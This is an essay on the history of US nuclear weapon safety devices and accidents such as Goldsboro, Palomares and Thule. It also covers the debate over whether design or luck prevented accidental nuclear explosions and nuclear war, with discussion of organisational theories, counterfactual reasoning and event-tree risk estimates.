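A nuclear bomb in a burning aircraft can explode regardless of any agreement between rival states. To prevent this, engineers built safety devices into the weapons and wrote down what each one was supposed to do, so these devices are the clearest candidates for design in the strict sense. *The History of Nuclear Weapon Safety Devices* (Plummer and Greenwood, 1998) reports that the United States had 32 accidents with nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980, and none caused even a partial nuclear explosion.

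Engineers had to make weapons that would always work when a president ordered their use and never work otherwise. These two demands conflict because most devices that prevent a mistaken explosion can also prevent an intended one. The political scientist Peter Feaver discussed this always/never dilemma in *Guarding the Guardians* (1992), and the journalist Eric Schlosser built his history of American weapon accidents, *Command and Control* (2013), around it.

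If a warhead has four safety switches in its firing circuit and each closes correctly 99 per cent of the time, about 4 warheads in 100 will fail when used, or about 40 in a force of 1,000. Codes take time to send and enter, and a surprise attack might kill the people who hold them. Commanders could argue that safety devices made war more likely, since an enemy who doubted that the weapons would work had less reason to fear retaliation.

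In 1959 General Thomas Power, who ran the Strategic Air Command's bombers and missiles, called the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion extremely remote. According to the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014), he wanted safety balanced against reliability and quick reaction. Around the same time, engineers at Sandia, the laboratory that designs the non-nuclear parts of American weapons, proposed an extra safety switch for missile warheads. The Army objected that it would hurt reliability, as Weaver recounts in *One in a Million, Given the Accident*. Sandia's staff called such switches "goofproofers", and Air Force officers replied that they had no "goof off" personnel, according to a Sandia history that the National Security Archive (2022) obtained.

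### From removable cores to sealed weapons

Safety was simpler in the early 1950s, because crews usually kept the nuclear core in a separate container and put it into the bomb shortly before use. A crash could set off the bomb's chemical explosive, but without the core there could be no nuclear explosion. As fear of a surprise Soviet attack grew, the military wanted weapons it could use immediately. From about 1957 the United States deployed sealed-pit weapons, which kept the core permanently inside. A briefing officer assured President Eisenhower in 1958 that the chance of one going off by accident "approaches zero".

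Part of the confidence that an accident would not cause a nuclear explosion came from physics. A shell of chemical explosive surrounds the weapon's core and has to go off at many points almost simultaneously to squeeze the core evenly. A bullet or a crash would normally set off the shell at one point, and the lopsided blast would scatter the core. Engineers call a weapon one-point safe if such a blast has almost no chance of starting a nuclear explosion. Some American designs did not meet this standard, as Wellerstein (2013) notes in *The final switch*.

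One-point safety doesn't help if the firing circuit operates, because the circuit sets off all the detonators together. To keep electricity out of it, engineers relied on a switch with a "safe" and an "arm" position, which a small motor turned when the crew sent it 28 volts. They also added environmental sensing devices, switches that close only in the conditions of real use. Sandia Lab News (2013) describes one modern missile in which an accelerometer closes its circuits only if the rocket's boost phase goes as it should. A warhead on a lorry never undergoes that acceleration. Sensing devices protect a bomb less well, because it falls through the air in much the same way whether or not the crew meant to drop it.

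### Goldsboro

Shortly after midnight on 24 January 1961, a B-52 carrying two Mark 39 hydrogen bombs was refuelling over the Atlantic. It was on airborne alert, which kept armed bombers in the air so that a surprise attack could not destroy them all. The tanker's crew saw fuel leaking from the bomber's right wing. The leak became a rupture, and the aircraft lost 37,000 pounds of fuel in two minutes. It broke up near Goldsboro, North Carolina, as the pilot prepared to land. Five of the eight crew survived. Each bomb had a yield of nearly four megatons, roughly 250 times that of the Hiroshima bomb.

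Pins kept each bomb's power supply from starting, and the crew could pull them from the cockpit with a lanyard. When the aircraft broke apart, the twisting airframe pulled the lanyards. The engineer H. D. Bickelman examined the wreckage for Sandia and described the state of both bombs in *Accident Report of B52G Aircraft Crash Near Seymour Johnson Air Force Base* (1961).

| Component | First bomb | Second bomb |
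| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety pins | Pulled out | Pulled out |
| Low-voltage battery | Fired | Fired |
| Parachute | Opened | Did not open |
| Timer | Ran its full course | Stopped on impact after 12 to 15 seconds |
| High-voltage battery | Fired | Did not fire |
| Arm/safe switch | On "safe" | Pointed to "arm", but the contacts had not moved there |

The first bomb came closer to exploding. Its pressure switches also closed as it fell, and when it hit the ground a crush switch sent the signal to fire. The arm/safe switch was still on "safe", so the signal did not reach the detonators. The second bomb buried itself in a field. The impact turned the indicator on its arm/safe switch to "arm" but wrecked the switch. The high-voltage battery had not come on. Part of that bomb is still underground.

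In 1969 Parker Jones, a safety specialist at Sandia, reviewed the accident in a secret memo subtitled "How I Learned to Mistrust the H-Bomb". He counted four safety mechanisms on the first bomb, three of which had done nothing to stop it from detonating. "One simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" had prevented a catastrophe, he wrote. The Christian Science Monitor's *How a Cold War nuke almost exploded in North Carolina* reports that he concluded this model of bomb was not safe enough for airborne alert. A more dramatic version, in which five of six safety devices failed, still circulates, for instance in Arms Control Wonk's *Why No Mushroom Clouds?* (2019), but Jones's count is the better evidence.

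Bickelman had taken a much calmer view in 1961, writing that the safety features of both bombs had behaved normally and that the first had done what a bomb released on "safe" should do. His view was reasonable for the timer, the batteries and the parachute, which are supposed to operate during a fall. But the pins failed, since they should have kept the sequence from starting. In a film Sandia made for its own staff, quoted by Wellerstein, the engineers accept that one could say either that the bomb worked exactly as designed or that all but one switch operated.

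The disagreement is about how dependable the last switch was. The same film mentions some 30 incidents in which that type of switch had moved to "arm" inadvertently. A crew member could move it by bumping it or playing with it out of boredom, and so could a short circuit, which seems likely when an aircraft breaks up in flight. In 1963 Defence Secretary McNamara told officials that only "the failure of two wires to cross" had averted a nuclear explosion. Nobody has published how many flights the 30 incidents came from, so they don't yield a probability. The switch prevented an accidental explosion, as its engineers intended, but the incidents suggest it might well have failed in a slightly different crash, so Goldsboro was partly design and partly luck.

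Readiness and safety did not always conflict. Power had complained about the lanyards in 1959 for operational reasons, and the Air Force was already removing them when the aircraft crashed. If it had finished sooner, the pins might have stayed in.

### The standards of 1968

Two more crashes forced a review of the safety rules. In January 1966 a B-52 collided with its tanker over Palomares in Spain. The chemical explosive in two of its four bombs detonated on impact, scattering plutonium over farmland but causing no nuclear explosion. This is good evidence for one-point safety, because the explosive detonated and the design limited the result. In January 1968 another B-52 crashed and burned near Thule in Greenland, destroying its four bombs. The Pentagon then ended airborne alert, seven years after Goldsboro (Arms Control Wonk, 2013).

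Two months after Thule, the Pentagon official Carl Walske set limits on the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion that are still essentially in force:

- one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime, in normal storage and handling;
- one in a million per accident, for a weapon in a fire, crash or similar event.

In April he added a limit for one-point safety. If the chemical explosive goes off at a single point, the chance of a nuclear yield above four pounds of TNT must be no more than one in a million.

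These standards were far stricter than earlier proposals. In the 1950s, a Defense Department study suggested tolerating one accidental hydrogen bomb explosion every 100,000 years and one accidental atomic bomb explosion every 125 years. It assumed that the public would accept nuclear accidents about as often as major natural disasters.

The accident record can't show that weapons meet Walske's standards. If a number of accidents pass without a nuclear explosion, the highest risk per accident compatible with that record is roughly three divided by the number of accidents, at the usual 95 per cent confidence. The 32 American accidents therefore rule out only a risk above about 9 per cent per accident, some 90,000 times Walske's limit of one in a million. Even this overstates the evidence, because many of the weapons had no core inside. Demonstrating one in a million would take about three million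 accidents, and demonstrating his other limit, one in a billion per weapon lifetime, would take about three billion weapon lifetimes, far more than the number of weapons ever built.

Deliberate tests can't confirm these figures either. Donnell (2011) explains in *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety* that they destroy expensive hardware and that no number of them could cover every combination of fire, crushing and stray electricity. Drell, Foster and Townes (1990), a panel of physicists who reviewed the arsenal for Congress, wrote in *Nuclear Warhead Safety* that it was "physically impossible" to confirm such figures for all contingencies.

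### Strong links, weak links and unique signals

Around 1968 Sandia set up a safety department, whose engineers tested components by burning and crushing them. Designers had assumed that a fire would melt soldered joints and break the circuit, and that a short circuit to ground would disable the weapon. According to Plummer and Greenwood, they were relying on the accident itself to create a safety device from charred insulation and melted solder. The tests showed instead that burned circuit boards could form new electrical connections and that wires from opposite sides of a warhead could touch.

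By 1972 Sandia had a new approach, called enhanced nuclear detonation safety. Its first element is a barrier that keeps stray electricity away from the detonators and the parts that fire them. The barrier needs openings for the weapon to work, and rugged mechanical switches called strong links block them. An engineer quoted in Sandia Lab News compares a pair of strong links to the doors of a vault.

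The old switch opened when it received 28 volts, but a strong link needs a unique signal, often a pattern of 24 pulses of two kinds in a fixed order. About 17 million such patterns exist, and engineers choose ones that a damaged circuit is very unlikely to produce. In most strong links, a single wrong pulse locks the mechanism permanently. The weapon does not store the pattern, so a short circuit inside it cannot release the pattern. The signal's purpose, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *The Unique Signal Concept for Detonation Safety in Nuclear Weapons* (1992), is to communicate unambiguously that somebody intends a detonation. Usually one strong link depends on a signal from the crew and the other on a correct flight path.

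No barrier survives every fire, so the weapon also has a weak link, a part that fails early and without which the weapon can't explode. This is often the capacitor that stores energy for the detonators. In burning jet fuel, the capacitor's materials melt and disable the weapon before the barrier or the strong links fail.

This design lets engineers argue for a failure rate of one in a million accidents without simulating a million accidents. If each strong link fails in no more than one accident in 1,000, and the failures are independent, both fail in no more than one in a million. Engineers can far more easily support a figure of one in 1,000 with tests, and the weak link relies on melting points, which are well understood.

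The argument depends on the links failing independently. Suppose one accident in 10,000 involved a fire that defeated both strong links before the weak link melted. The overall risk would then be about one in 10,000, a hundred times the limit, however well each link had performed in separate tests. Such a fire is plausible. In the first generation of these devices, the capacitor was not always close to the strong links, and a local hot spot could damage a strong link first. Engineers later moved the parts closer together and used different mechanisms for the two links. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued more generally that complex systems fail through combinations of faults that their designers don't foresee.

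Insensitive high explosive, which entered the arsenal in 1979, mainly reduces the danger of scattered plutonium. Ordinary high explosive can detonate in an impact at about 100 miles an hour, while the insensitive kind requires at least 1,200. But insensitive explosive has only about two-thirds of the energy per pound, so the warhead has to be bigger and heavier. In 1983 the government chose ordinary explosive for the W88, a warhead for the Navy's new Trident missile. The safer explosive would have required a modest cut in yield, about 10 per cent less range, or seven warheads on each missile instead of eight.

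### How long the older weapons stayed

The new safety system first entered service in 1977, in one model of bomb. In 1974 a Sandia vice president, Glenn Fowler, had warned the government that seven types of air-delivered weapon needed to be replaced or modified. Sandia's engineers took a board of burned components to their briefings, and some defence officials were furious because they saw it as an attack on their management. The Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission responded with what a Sandia veteran, William Stevens, called "mostly delaying actions", according to the National Security Archive.

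A review in the mid-1970s could not establish how unsafe the older weapons were. Because no accidental nuclear explosion had ever happened, senior officials decided they could commission more studies and improve the arsenal gradually. This was poor reasoning, because a few dozen accidents can prove little. The House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990) records that a presidential task group later found it "distressing" that modifications began only in 1984, when engineers had identified the remedies in 1973. The delay was partly because new weapons took priority in the budget over repairs to old ones.

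The W69, the warhead of a short-range missile carried by bombers that stood on runways ready to take off, caused the most concern. Experts had warned since 1974 that a fire on the aircraft might scatter the warhead's plutonium or even cause a nuclear explosion. In September 1980 a B-52 carrying these missiles caught fire on the ground at Grand Forks, North Dakota, and a strong wind blew the flames away from the missiles. The missiles remained on alert until June 1990, when the government removed them after the directors of the weapons laboratories had testified to Congress and the *Washington Post* had published the story.

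In the same week as the Grand Forks fire, a repairman in a missile silo near Damascus, Arkansas, dropped a heavy socket, which fell about 70 feet and punctured a fuel tank. About eight hours later the fuel exploded, killing one man and hurling the missile out of the silo. Searchers found its nine-megaton warhead nearby, intact. The warhead was designed in the early 1960s, before strong links existed.

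### Locks against people

Strong links protect against accidents, while permissive action links, which are coded locks, protect against people who have the weapon but no authority to use it. Bellovin (2004) writes in *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography* that the locks were originally meant to control allies. By 1960 American warheads were sitting on allied aircraft and missiles in Europe, sometimes with only a few American guards. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered locks for the weapons there. The two-person rule addresses a similar danger by forbidding anyone to be alone with a weapon. According to Nuclear Weapon Archive, some locks build in this rule by requiring two different codes at nearly the same time.

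The Navy made the least use of locks, since a submarine that could not receive a code could not retaliate. A safety review of its Polaris A-3 missile found that a knowledgeable crew member could launch the missile by tampering with the launch circuits, and the Navy had to spend millions of dollars on changes. In 1990, Drell and colleagues found that a Trident crew still needed no outside code to launch, only an outside order.

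The best-known story about the locks concerns the Minuteman, the main American land-based missile. Bruce Blair, who served as a Minuteman launch officer in the early 1970s, said that the Strategic Air Command had installed the locks McNamara wanted but set them all to zeros, a combination everyone knew. When Blair told him decades later, McNamara said he was "absolutely shocked and outraged", according to an account quoted in *How likely is a failure of nuclear deterrence*. The Air Force has since told Congress that nobody ever used a code of eight zeros to enable a Minuteman. Blair remembered the setting from his launch checklist, and the Air Force had a reason to be embarrassed, but without the original documents the question remains open. If Blair was right, missile crews still had to turn their keys together, and normally a crew in another bunker had to do the same. But the president's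 control over the missiles would have depended on the crews' discipline rather than on the lock.

Historians know far less about Soviet weapons. McNamara said in 1963 that Moscow was probably spending less than Washington on preventing accidental launches, but he was guessing. For many years the Soviet Union relied mainly on custody, with special units keeping warheads apart from the missiles and aircraft that would carry them. Like the American practice of removable cores, this made the weapons slower to use. The Soviet Union did not copy the airborne alert that led to the worst American accidents, but it did lose nuclear-armed submarines, including one that sank near Bermuda in 1986 after an explosion in a missile tube. None of these losses caused a nuclear explosion, but without open records nobody outside Russia can judge how much the design of the warheads helped prevent one.

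Weaver suggests sharing some safety technology with newer nuclear states such as India and Pakistan. One risk is that a state with safer weapons might feel able to keep more of them ready to fire.

### Which years the engineering explains

Engineering is nearly the whole reason that no American weapon caused an accidental nuclear explosion before about 1957. In most accidents the core was not in the bomb, and keeping it out would have prevented a nuclear explosion in almost any crash.

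Luck mattered most between the arrival of sealed weapons and the end of airborne alert in 1968. The design of the explosive shell protected against the most common kind of accident, as Palomares showed, but the electrical safeguards were much weaker. They rested on assumptions that later tests disproved, and at Goldsboro only one safeguard held.

From 1968 until about 1990, safety improved mainly because fewer weapons were exposed to danger. After the United States stopped flying bombers armed with nuclear weapons, no American accident scattered plutonium again. At the start of 1990, only 52 per cent of the arsenal had strong links and weak links, and 25 per cent had insensitive explosive. Nobody could show that an older weapon would be safe in a fierce fire, though it might have been.

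Retirements then removed most of the worst designs. The Los Alamos Study Group's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* judged in the mid-1990s that these retirements had largely resolved the concerns of 1990, although in 1998 the oldest weapons still lacked strong links that need a unique signal. At a 2012 workshop on weapon safety, most participants were not greatly worried about existing warheads. Their confidence is reasonable, but it rests on physics, component tests and computer models, since no modern American warhead has been in an accident like Goldsboro. In 2008 a fire in a Minuteman silo in Wyoming burned itself out, and nobody knew about it until a maintenance crew arrived five days later. The fire destroyed cables leading to the missile but did not reach the warhead.

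## The case that luck decided the outcome

In 1980, a B-52 caught fire at Grand Forks, and by chance the wind blew the flames away from its nuclear missiles. People who credit luck with preventing nuclear war point to episodes like this one. The careful ones argue only that deterrence, treaties and locks are not enough to explain 81 years without nuclear use, not that these measures did nothing.

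Suppose, for illustration, that the world has been through 20 incidents, and that without precautions each had an even chance of ending in a nuclear explosion. The chance of getting through all 20 without an explosion would have been about one in a million. If safeguards cut the risk in each incident to 5 per cent, that chance rises to 36 per cent. This is more than 300,000 times higher, but at least one explosion would still be more likely than not.

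Pelopidas told CORDIS, the European Commission's research news service, that luck as well as deterrence had prevented unwanted nuclear explosions. He and Kjølv Egeland accept in OUPblog's *Nuclear risk analysis will not save us* that electronic locks and crisis communications can reduce the risk.

### What officials have said

Several people who helped run American nuclear policy later said that luck had played a large part. In a 1969 article, Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state who advised Kennedy during the Cuban missile crisis, attributed its peaceful end to "plain dumb luck". McNamara said that both sides had "absolutely lucked out" (quoted in Hatfield, *Luck in war*). According to Rowan's *A Perfect Record*, William Perry, defence secretary under President Clinton, has also stressed luck. General Lee Butler, who commanded the American strategic nuclear forces in the early 1990s,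 credited "some combination of skill, luck and divine intervention" and suspected that divine intervention had contributed most (*General Lee Butler Addresses the Canadian Network Against Nuclear Weapons*, 1999).

Acheson and McNamara meant different things by luck. Acheson had urged Kennedy to bomb the missile sites in Cuba, and thought a milder policy had worked only because Khrushchev lost his nerve. The New York Review of Books quotes his complaint that Washington was too eager to settle when it should have tightened the thumbscrew every day. He also considered Kennedy indecisive, according to Papers Past's *Kennedy was out of his depth* (1971). Calling the outcome lucky let him keep believing his own advice had been sound. McNamara had helped manage the crisis and could have claimed some credit, which makes his remark more persuasive. But by the time he made it, he had become a prominent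 critic of nuclear weapons.

For three years Butler took part in monthly exercises in which the president had at most 12 minutes to decide how to answer an attack. In January 1991, on his first day in command, he saw the full war plan for the first time in a 30-year career. It assigned about 10,000 weapons to 12,500 targets, and he went through the targets one by one. This experience made him an authority on how destructive a nuclear war would have been and how little time a president would have had to think, but less of one on how close such a war had come. In the same speech he claimed that six of the seven safety devices on a bomb at Goldsboro had failed, whereas Jones, who reviewed the accident for Sandia, counted three of four. Butler was by then campaigning for abolition, and the Center for Public Integrity reported in 2016 that he thought Washington was moving far too slowly.

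Officials who attended the same meetings in October 1962 also disagreed about the danger. *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Hellman, 2022) collects their estimates. The treasury secretary, Douglas Dillon, saw no real risk of a nuclear exchange. Bundy put it at one in 100. Kennedy put the odds of war, not necessarily nuclear, between one in three and even. None of them knew that Soviet submarines near Cuba carried nuclear torpedoes. In 2021 Perry told Hellman that he agreed with a rough estimate of 1 per cent a year for the risk of a major nuclear war. If that had been the risk since 1945, avoiding such a war until 2021 would have taken some luck, since the chance of doing so would have been about 47 per cent.

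Other officials have denied that luck mattered much. Rowan quotes a former Air Force chief of staff who thought the chance of a missile launch without the president's authorisation was as close to zero as anything he could imagine. He and McNamara could both be right, because unauthorised launch is only one way a nuclear war could start. Donald Rumsfeld, another former defence secretary, said that resolve and courage had won the Cold War, not luck, but winning the Cold War is different from avoiding a nuclear war during it.

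Officials are most useful as witnesses to what they did not know or control at the time. A historian with documents from both sides may be better placed than they are to judge whether a small change would have led to war.

### Escaping disaster without control

Officials had talked about nuclear luck for decades before Pelopidas (2020), in *Power, luck, and scholarly responsibility at the end of the world(s)*, offered a definition of it. He starts from control practices, the procedures and devices that people use to prevent an unwanted nuclear explosion, and distinguishes three ways in which the absence of an explosion can be due to something else:

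- It can be independent of control practices, as when the wind blew the right way at Grand Forks.
- It can happen in spite of them, as in 1968, when the bomber that crashed near Thule was there to guard against false warnings and could have caused one.
- It can result from their failure, as in 1983, when by most accounts the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov departed from procedure and rightly dismissed a warning of American missiles.

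The last kind is the least obvious example of luck. An officer who breaks a rule for a good reason is exercising control, even though the government that wrote the rule is not. As with the lifeguard who happened to come to work early, the officer may have acted with skill, but the government was lucky to have that officer on duty.

The definition also does not establish how likely an explosion was. At Grand Forks, for instance, the wind may have prevented only a spill of plutonium, not a nuclear explosion. A long list of failures of control practices therefore does not show that nuclear war nearly began that many times.

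### Why experts may overrate control

In *The unbearable lightness of luck* (2017), Pelopidas argues that overconfidence in control is dangerous. A leader who thinks nuclear crises are manageable has less reason to avoid one. He used previously unstudied French records to trace how France came to interpret the Cuban crisis, and he disputes the common assumption that nuclear weapons automatically frighten leaders into caution. If he is right, some of the caution of the late Cold War may have depended on people who remembered being frightened in 1962, and the last senior participants in that crisis have died.

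If every year without nuclear war counts as evidence of control, only a nuclear war could count against it. Yet people in nuclear-armed countries commonly see the decades since 1945 as a vindication of deterrence, according to Lewis and Pelopidas (2014) in *Too Close for Comfort*. Psychological biases may partly explain why. McDermott (2026), in *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability*, lists overconfidence among the biases that affect nuclear decisions, along with the illusion of validity, which is unwarranted faith in one's own judgement. McDermott worries most about authoritarian leaders, because institutions and public opinion restrain them less.

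Pelopidas has also accused American nuclear specialists of "self-censorship", as Evangelista recounts in Maguire, Evangelista and colleagues (2023), *Roundtable Review 15-17*, a set of reviews of a book by Pelopidas. The charge is hard to test, because a scholar who plays down luck may have read the evidence differently. Another reviewer, Grégoire Mallard, recommended the book to the French public but found its assumptions about method debatable.

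Pelopidas and Egeland argue both that nuclear risks are effectively unmeasurable and that leading advocates of risk reduction have systematically underestimated them. These claims are hard to reconcile, because showing that an estimate is too low requires some idea of the true figure. The charge of underestimation is stronger for particular episodes, where archives can show that leaders thought they controlled something they didn't, such as the movements of their own forces.

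### Two theories of dangerous organisations

Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993) used the history of American nuclear forces to test two theories about why dangerous organisations have accidents. He focused on the records of the Strategic Air Command, which had a reputation for excellent control.

Perrow developed normal accident theory after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in 1979. He argued that a system that is both complex and tightly coupled will eventually have a serious accident, however well people run it. In a complex system, parts can affect each other in ways nobody foresaw. In a tightly coupled system, each failure leads quickly to the next, leaving people little time to step in. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so a failure in one department rarely spreads to the others, while a dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple.

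High reliability theory came largely from researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts. They studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, where people do dangerous work with remarkably few accidents, and tried to identify what these organisations did right.

| | High reliability theory | Normal accident theory |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leaders | Put safety first | Weigh safety against readiness, budgets and careers |
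| Backups | Make the system safer | Can add complexity and hide faults |
| Mistakes | Teach the organisation to do better | Often lead to blame and secrecy |

The Strategic Air Command looked like an easy case for high reliability theory, because it had plenty of money, strict discipline and no accidental nuclear explosions. Sagan reasoned that if the theory was right, he should find few serious near-accidents and evidence that the command had learned from them promptly. Instead he found many dangerous incidents, some of them caused partly by safety measures.

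One example is the B-52 that the Strategic Air Command kept over Thule to monitor the American early warning radar there. If the radar went silent, the crew could look and report whether the cause was an attack or a broken cable. Sensors near the base would also signal a nuclear explosion. The bomber carried four hydrogen bombs, and it crashed about seven miles from the base. If one of the bombs had produced a nuclear explosion, the radar and the bomber could both have gone silent just as the sensors reported a blast. Planners treated these checks as independent, but all of them would have falsely indicated a Soviet attack. The bombs' one-point safety made such an explosion very unlikely, but Sagan found no sign that the planners had considered the possibility.

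During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, apparently a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm that also rang at other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, the alarm was miswired and sent pilots running to interceptors armed with nuclear missiles. An officer drove onto the runway to stop them before they took off.

Backup sensors can raise or lower the risk of acting on a false alarm, depending on how a government uses them. Suppose two sensors each have a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm in a given year and fail independently. A government that acts when either gives a warning has about a 2 per cent chance of acting on a false alarm that year. Waiting until both agree cuts the chance to about 0.01 per cent but makes the government more likely to miss a real attack, so the always/never dilemma affects warning systems as well as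 bombs.

Sagan concluded that the evidence favoured normal accident theory. Officers had reasons to hide mistakes that could damage their careers or their service, and secrecy kept outsiders from finding them. The government did learn some lessons, such as ending airborne alert and installing strong links, but it took years. Other research on learning is mixed. Kalanyos (2026), in *What Luck Has to Do With It*, studied the war scares of 1983 and found that experiencing nuclear luck can make decision-makers more careful. But according to IPS's *Nuclear ‘Close-Calls’ Prove Deterrence No Guarantee for Peace* (2026), the political scientist Sarah Bidgood warned at a United Nations event in May that a close call may only reinforce what leaders already believe. A leader who values nuclear weapons might want more of them afterwards.

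La Porte objected that Sagan had set up a false contest, since the Berkeley group had described how some organisations achieve good records and had never promised that accidents would not happen. Near-accidents are also an awkward test of the two theories, because in each one something went wrong and then something stopped it, so both sides can cite it as evidence. Sagan's best evidence is the cases where a safety measure created the danger, because high reliability theory gives little reason to expect them.

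### Whether luck explains anything

Calling an outcome lucky means that the same precautions might not produce it next time. This can be true even when the causes are known. A meteorologist could have listed the causes of the wind at Grand Forks, but nobody controlled it. The objection that luck is just a name for untraced causes is stronger where the records are poor, as with the lost Soviet submarines, because calling those outcomes lucky would be a guess.

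Surviving 20 close calls may suggest competence rather than luck, but 20 is too few to show that the risk in each was low. Hales, drawing on the philosopher Joshua Shepherd, links control to how often people succeed in doing what they intend, and by that measure the nuclear states have done very well. Their record is strong evidence that most close calls were much safer than a coin toss. But at the usual 95 per cent confidence, 20 escapes rule out only an average risk above about 14 per cent per incident. A system that fails on average once in 20 incidents will often have the same record after 20 as one that fails once in 2,000.

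A related objection is that armed forces choose and train their officers, so an officer's caution may be a result of design. This depends on what the other officers on the roster would have done. If nearly all of them would have doubted the same warning, the outcome did not depend on who was on duty, and the training deserves the credit. Petrov evidently did not think they would have. Weiner quotes him in *The Ethics of Choosing Deterrence* as saying, "They were lucky it was me on shift that night." He was judging his own colleagues, so the remark should be taken seriously, but it does not settle the question.

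An accident rarely starts a war by itself, because someone still has to decide how to respond. Pauly and McDermott make this point in a study of nuclear brinkmanship. But they add that people differ in how well they control their reactions to humiliation or provocation, so some of the luck may lie in who holds office when an accident happens.

### Whether deterrence fails safe

Engineers call a device fail-safe if it is harmless when it breaks down. The air brakes on a train clamp on when a hose bursts. Weiner argues that most accounts of the Cold War treat deterrence as fail-safe. They assume that when something goes wrong, calmer people will prevail, the technical safeguards will work and leaders will choose not to launch. Weiner, following Pelopidas, attributes the good outcomes to luck instead. He also says that the bombs at Goldsboro probably should have detonated, which is too strong,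 because the wreckage suggests only that one of them might have.

Some parts of the system did fail safe. From the late 1950s, American bombers that took off on a warning would turn back at a set point unless they received a coded order to continue, so a broken radio would have stopped an attack. Launch on warning has no such protection, because a faulty sensor pushes the president towards firing and nobody can call the missiles back. A government also could not make everything fail safe and still rely on Schelling's threat.

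Weiner argues that if luck is part of deterrence, citizens of a democracy are being asked to accept a gamble and should be able to refuse it, which secrecy about nuclear planning makes difficult. Weiner also thinks that American strategy has become less forgiving of mistakes. A threat to destroy a whole society can work even if the government making it has badly misjudged what the enemy values, but a government threatening limited strikes needs to know how much damage would make the enemy back down and how much would make it retaliate.

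## How to judge whether a war that did not happen came close

Every explanation of nuclear non-use depends on a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened if some past fact had been different. Nobody can check such a claim by observation. Believers in deterrence think there would probably have been a third world war without the bomb, while Mueller thinks there would not have been. Pelopidas thinks some incidents could easily have ended in a nuclear explosion.

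Fearon (1991), in *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science*, argued that claims about what would have happened are unavoidable. Researchers who can't run an experiment can either imagine the same situation without the supposed cause or look for real cases that lack it. Real cases are scarce because there has been only one Cold War. Statistical studies face the same problem. Rauchhaus's comparison of pairs of nuclear-armed states with other pairs also depends on how often the nuclear-armed pairs would have fought without the bomb. Fearon advised researchers to state such assumptions openly and defend them.

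The danger with counterfactuals is that people imagine whatever past suits them. The historian E. H. Carr dismissed counterfactual history as a parlour game. Levy (2015), in *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis*, accepts that "counterfactuals of convenience" are common but thinks rules can make them harder to get away with.

### Rules for imagining a different past

Philip Tetlock and Aaron Belkin published the first systematic set of rules in 1996, and Richard Ned Lebow and Levy later added to it. The Goldsboro accident is a good case to try them on because engineers recorded the state of both bombs. One claim to test is that the first bomb would have exploded if its arm/safe switch had moved to "arm".

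A claim that war came close has to specify what would have gone differently and what would have followed. "Goldsboro was nearly a disaster" is too vague to test, because the disaster could be scattered plutonium, a nuclear explosion or a war. But adding detail makes a scenario less likely. One with five steps, each 80 per cent likely, has only a 33 per cent chance of happening as described.

The imagined change should be small and easy to picture, which Tetlock and Belkin call a minimal rewrite of history. Levy's model example is the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand in 1914, because the plot could easily have failed. A different outcome for the switch at Goldsboro also fits this standard well, since switches of that type had moved by accident in about 30 incidents. Supposing that the United States never kept armed bombers in the air fits it poorly, because the Air Force would have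 had to protect its bombers from surprise attack in some other way, and nobody knows what accidents that would have caused.

The other assumptions in a counterfactual, called connecting principles, must be compatible with the change and with each other. The economist Robert Fogel estimated how the American economy would have grown without railways, and assumed that cars would have arrived sooner. The philosopher Jon Elster objected that a country able to build cars could also have built railways. It is easy to make a similar mistake about the second bomb at Goldsboro. An explosion would have required at least two separate changes, though the bomb can sound even closer to exploding than the first because the indicator on its switch pointed to "arm". Its high-voltage battery had not fired, apparently because the bomb hit the ground before its timer finished, and it fell that fast because its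 parachute had not opened. With an open parachute, the timer could have finished, but the bomb would have landed more gently, and it was the hard landing that turned the indicator.

Each step also has to fit the known facts and rest on a theory that has passed tests elsewhere. Physics explains how a closed switch would lead to an explosion. Whether an explosion in North Carolina would lead to a nuclear war depends on how frightened officials behave, and theories of that are much weaker. Fearon later proposed trusting only counterfactuals with short chains of well-understood causes. By that standard, one can say with some confidence that Goldsboro came close to an accidental explosion, but not that it came close to a war.

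Finally, even if one event had gone differently, later events might have led to the same outcome. Lebow calls claims of this kind second-order counterfactuals, while Levy prefers "redirecting" counterfactuals. Many accounts treat a Vietcong attack on the American base at Pleiku in 1965 as a cause of American escalation in Vietnam, but Bundy remarked that "Pleikus are like streetcars", meaning that another would soon have come along. If a bomb had exploded at Goldsboro, officials would soon have learned that a bomber was missing and that no other bombs were falling, which might have been enough to prevent retaliation. The same caution applies to claims that a single officer prevented a war, since a superior might also have stopped it.

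Even arguments that follow these rules can conflict. Lebow thinks that if the archduke had lived, Russia's growing strength would have forced Germany to adopt a defensive strategy by 1917, making war much less likely. Levy replies that German leaders would have seen this coming and had more reason to attack first. The historian Paul Schroeder asked instead how much would have had to change in 1914 for peace to last, and concluded that it was too much. A similar test is useful for wars that didn't happen. The fewer and smaller the changes needed to cause one, the closer it came.

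### Four barriers between an alarm and a launch

Engineers use event trees to estimate the risk of rare accidents. They list the barriers between a fault and a disaster, estimate how often each one fails, and multiply the probabilities along the branch where every barrier fails.

Suppose a radar reports missiles that don't exist. The crew at the warning centre may dismiss the report, a second sensor may show nothing, commanders may advise waiting, and the president may decline to fire. If each barrier fails one time in ten, and the failures are independent, the chance of a launch is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 10,000. A country could have 100 such alarms with only about a 1 per cent chance that any of them would lead to a launch.

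But the failures may share a cause. In a severe international crisis, the crew, the commanders and the president would all be readier to believe in an attack, and operators might mistake noise on the second sensor for a missile. Suppose that one alarm in 20 comes during such a crisis, and that each barrier then fails half the time. At other times each fails just under 8 per cent of the time, which keeps its overall failure rate at one in ten. The chance that an alarm ends in a launch is now

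(0.05 × 0.5⁴) + (0.95 × 0.079⁴) ≈ 0.0032

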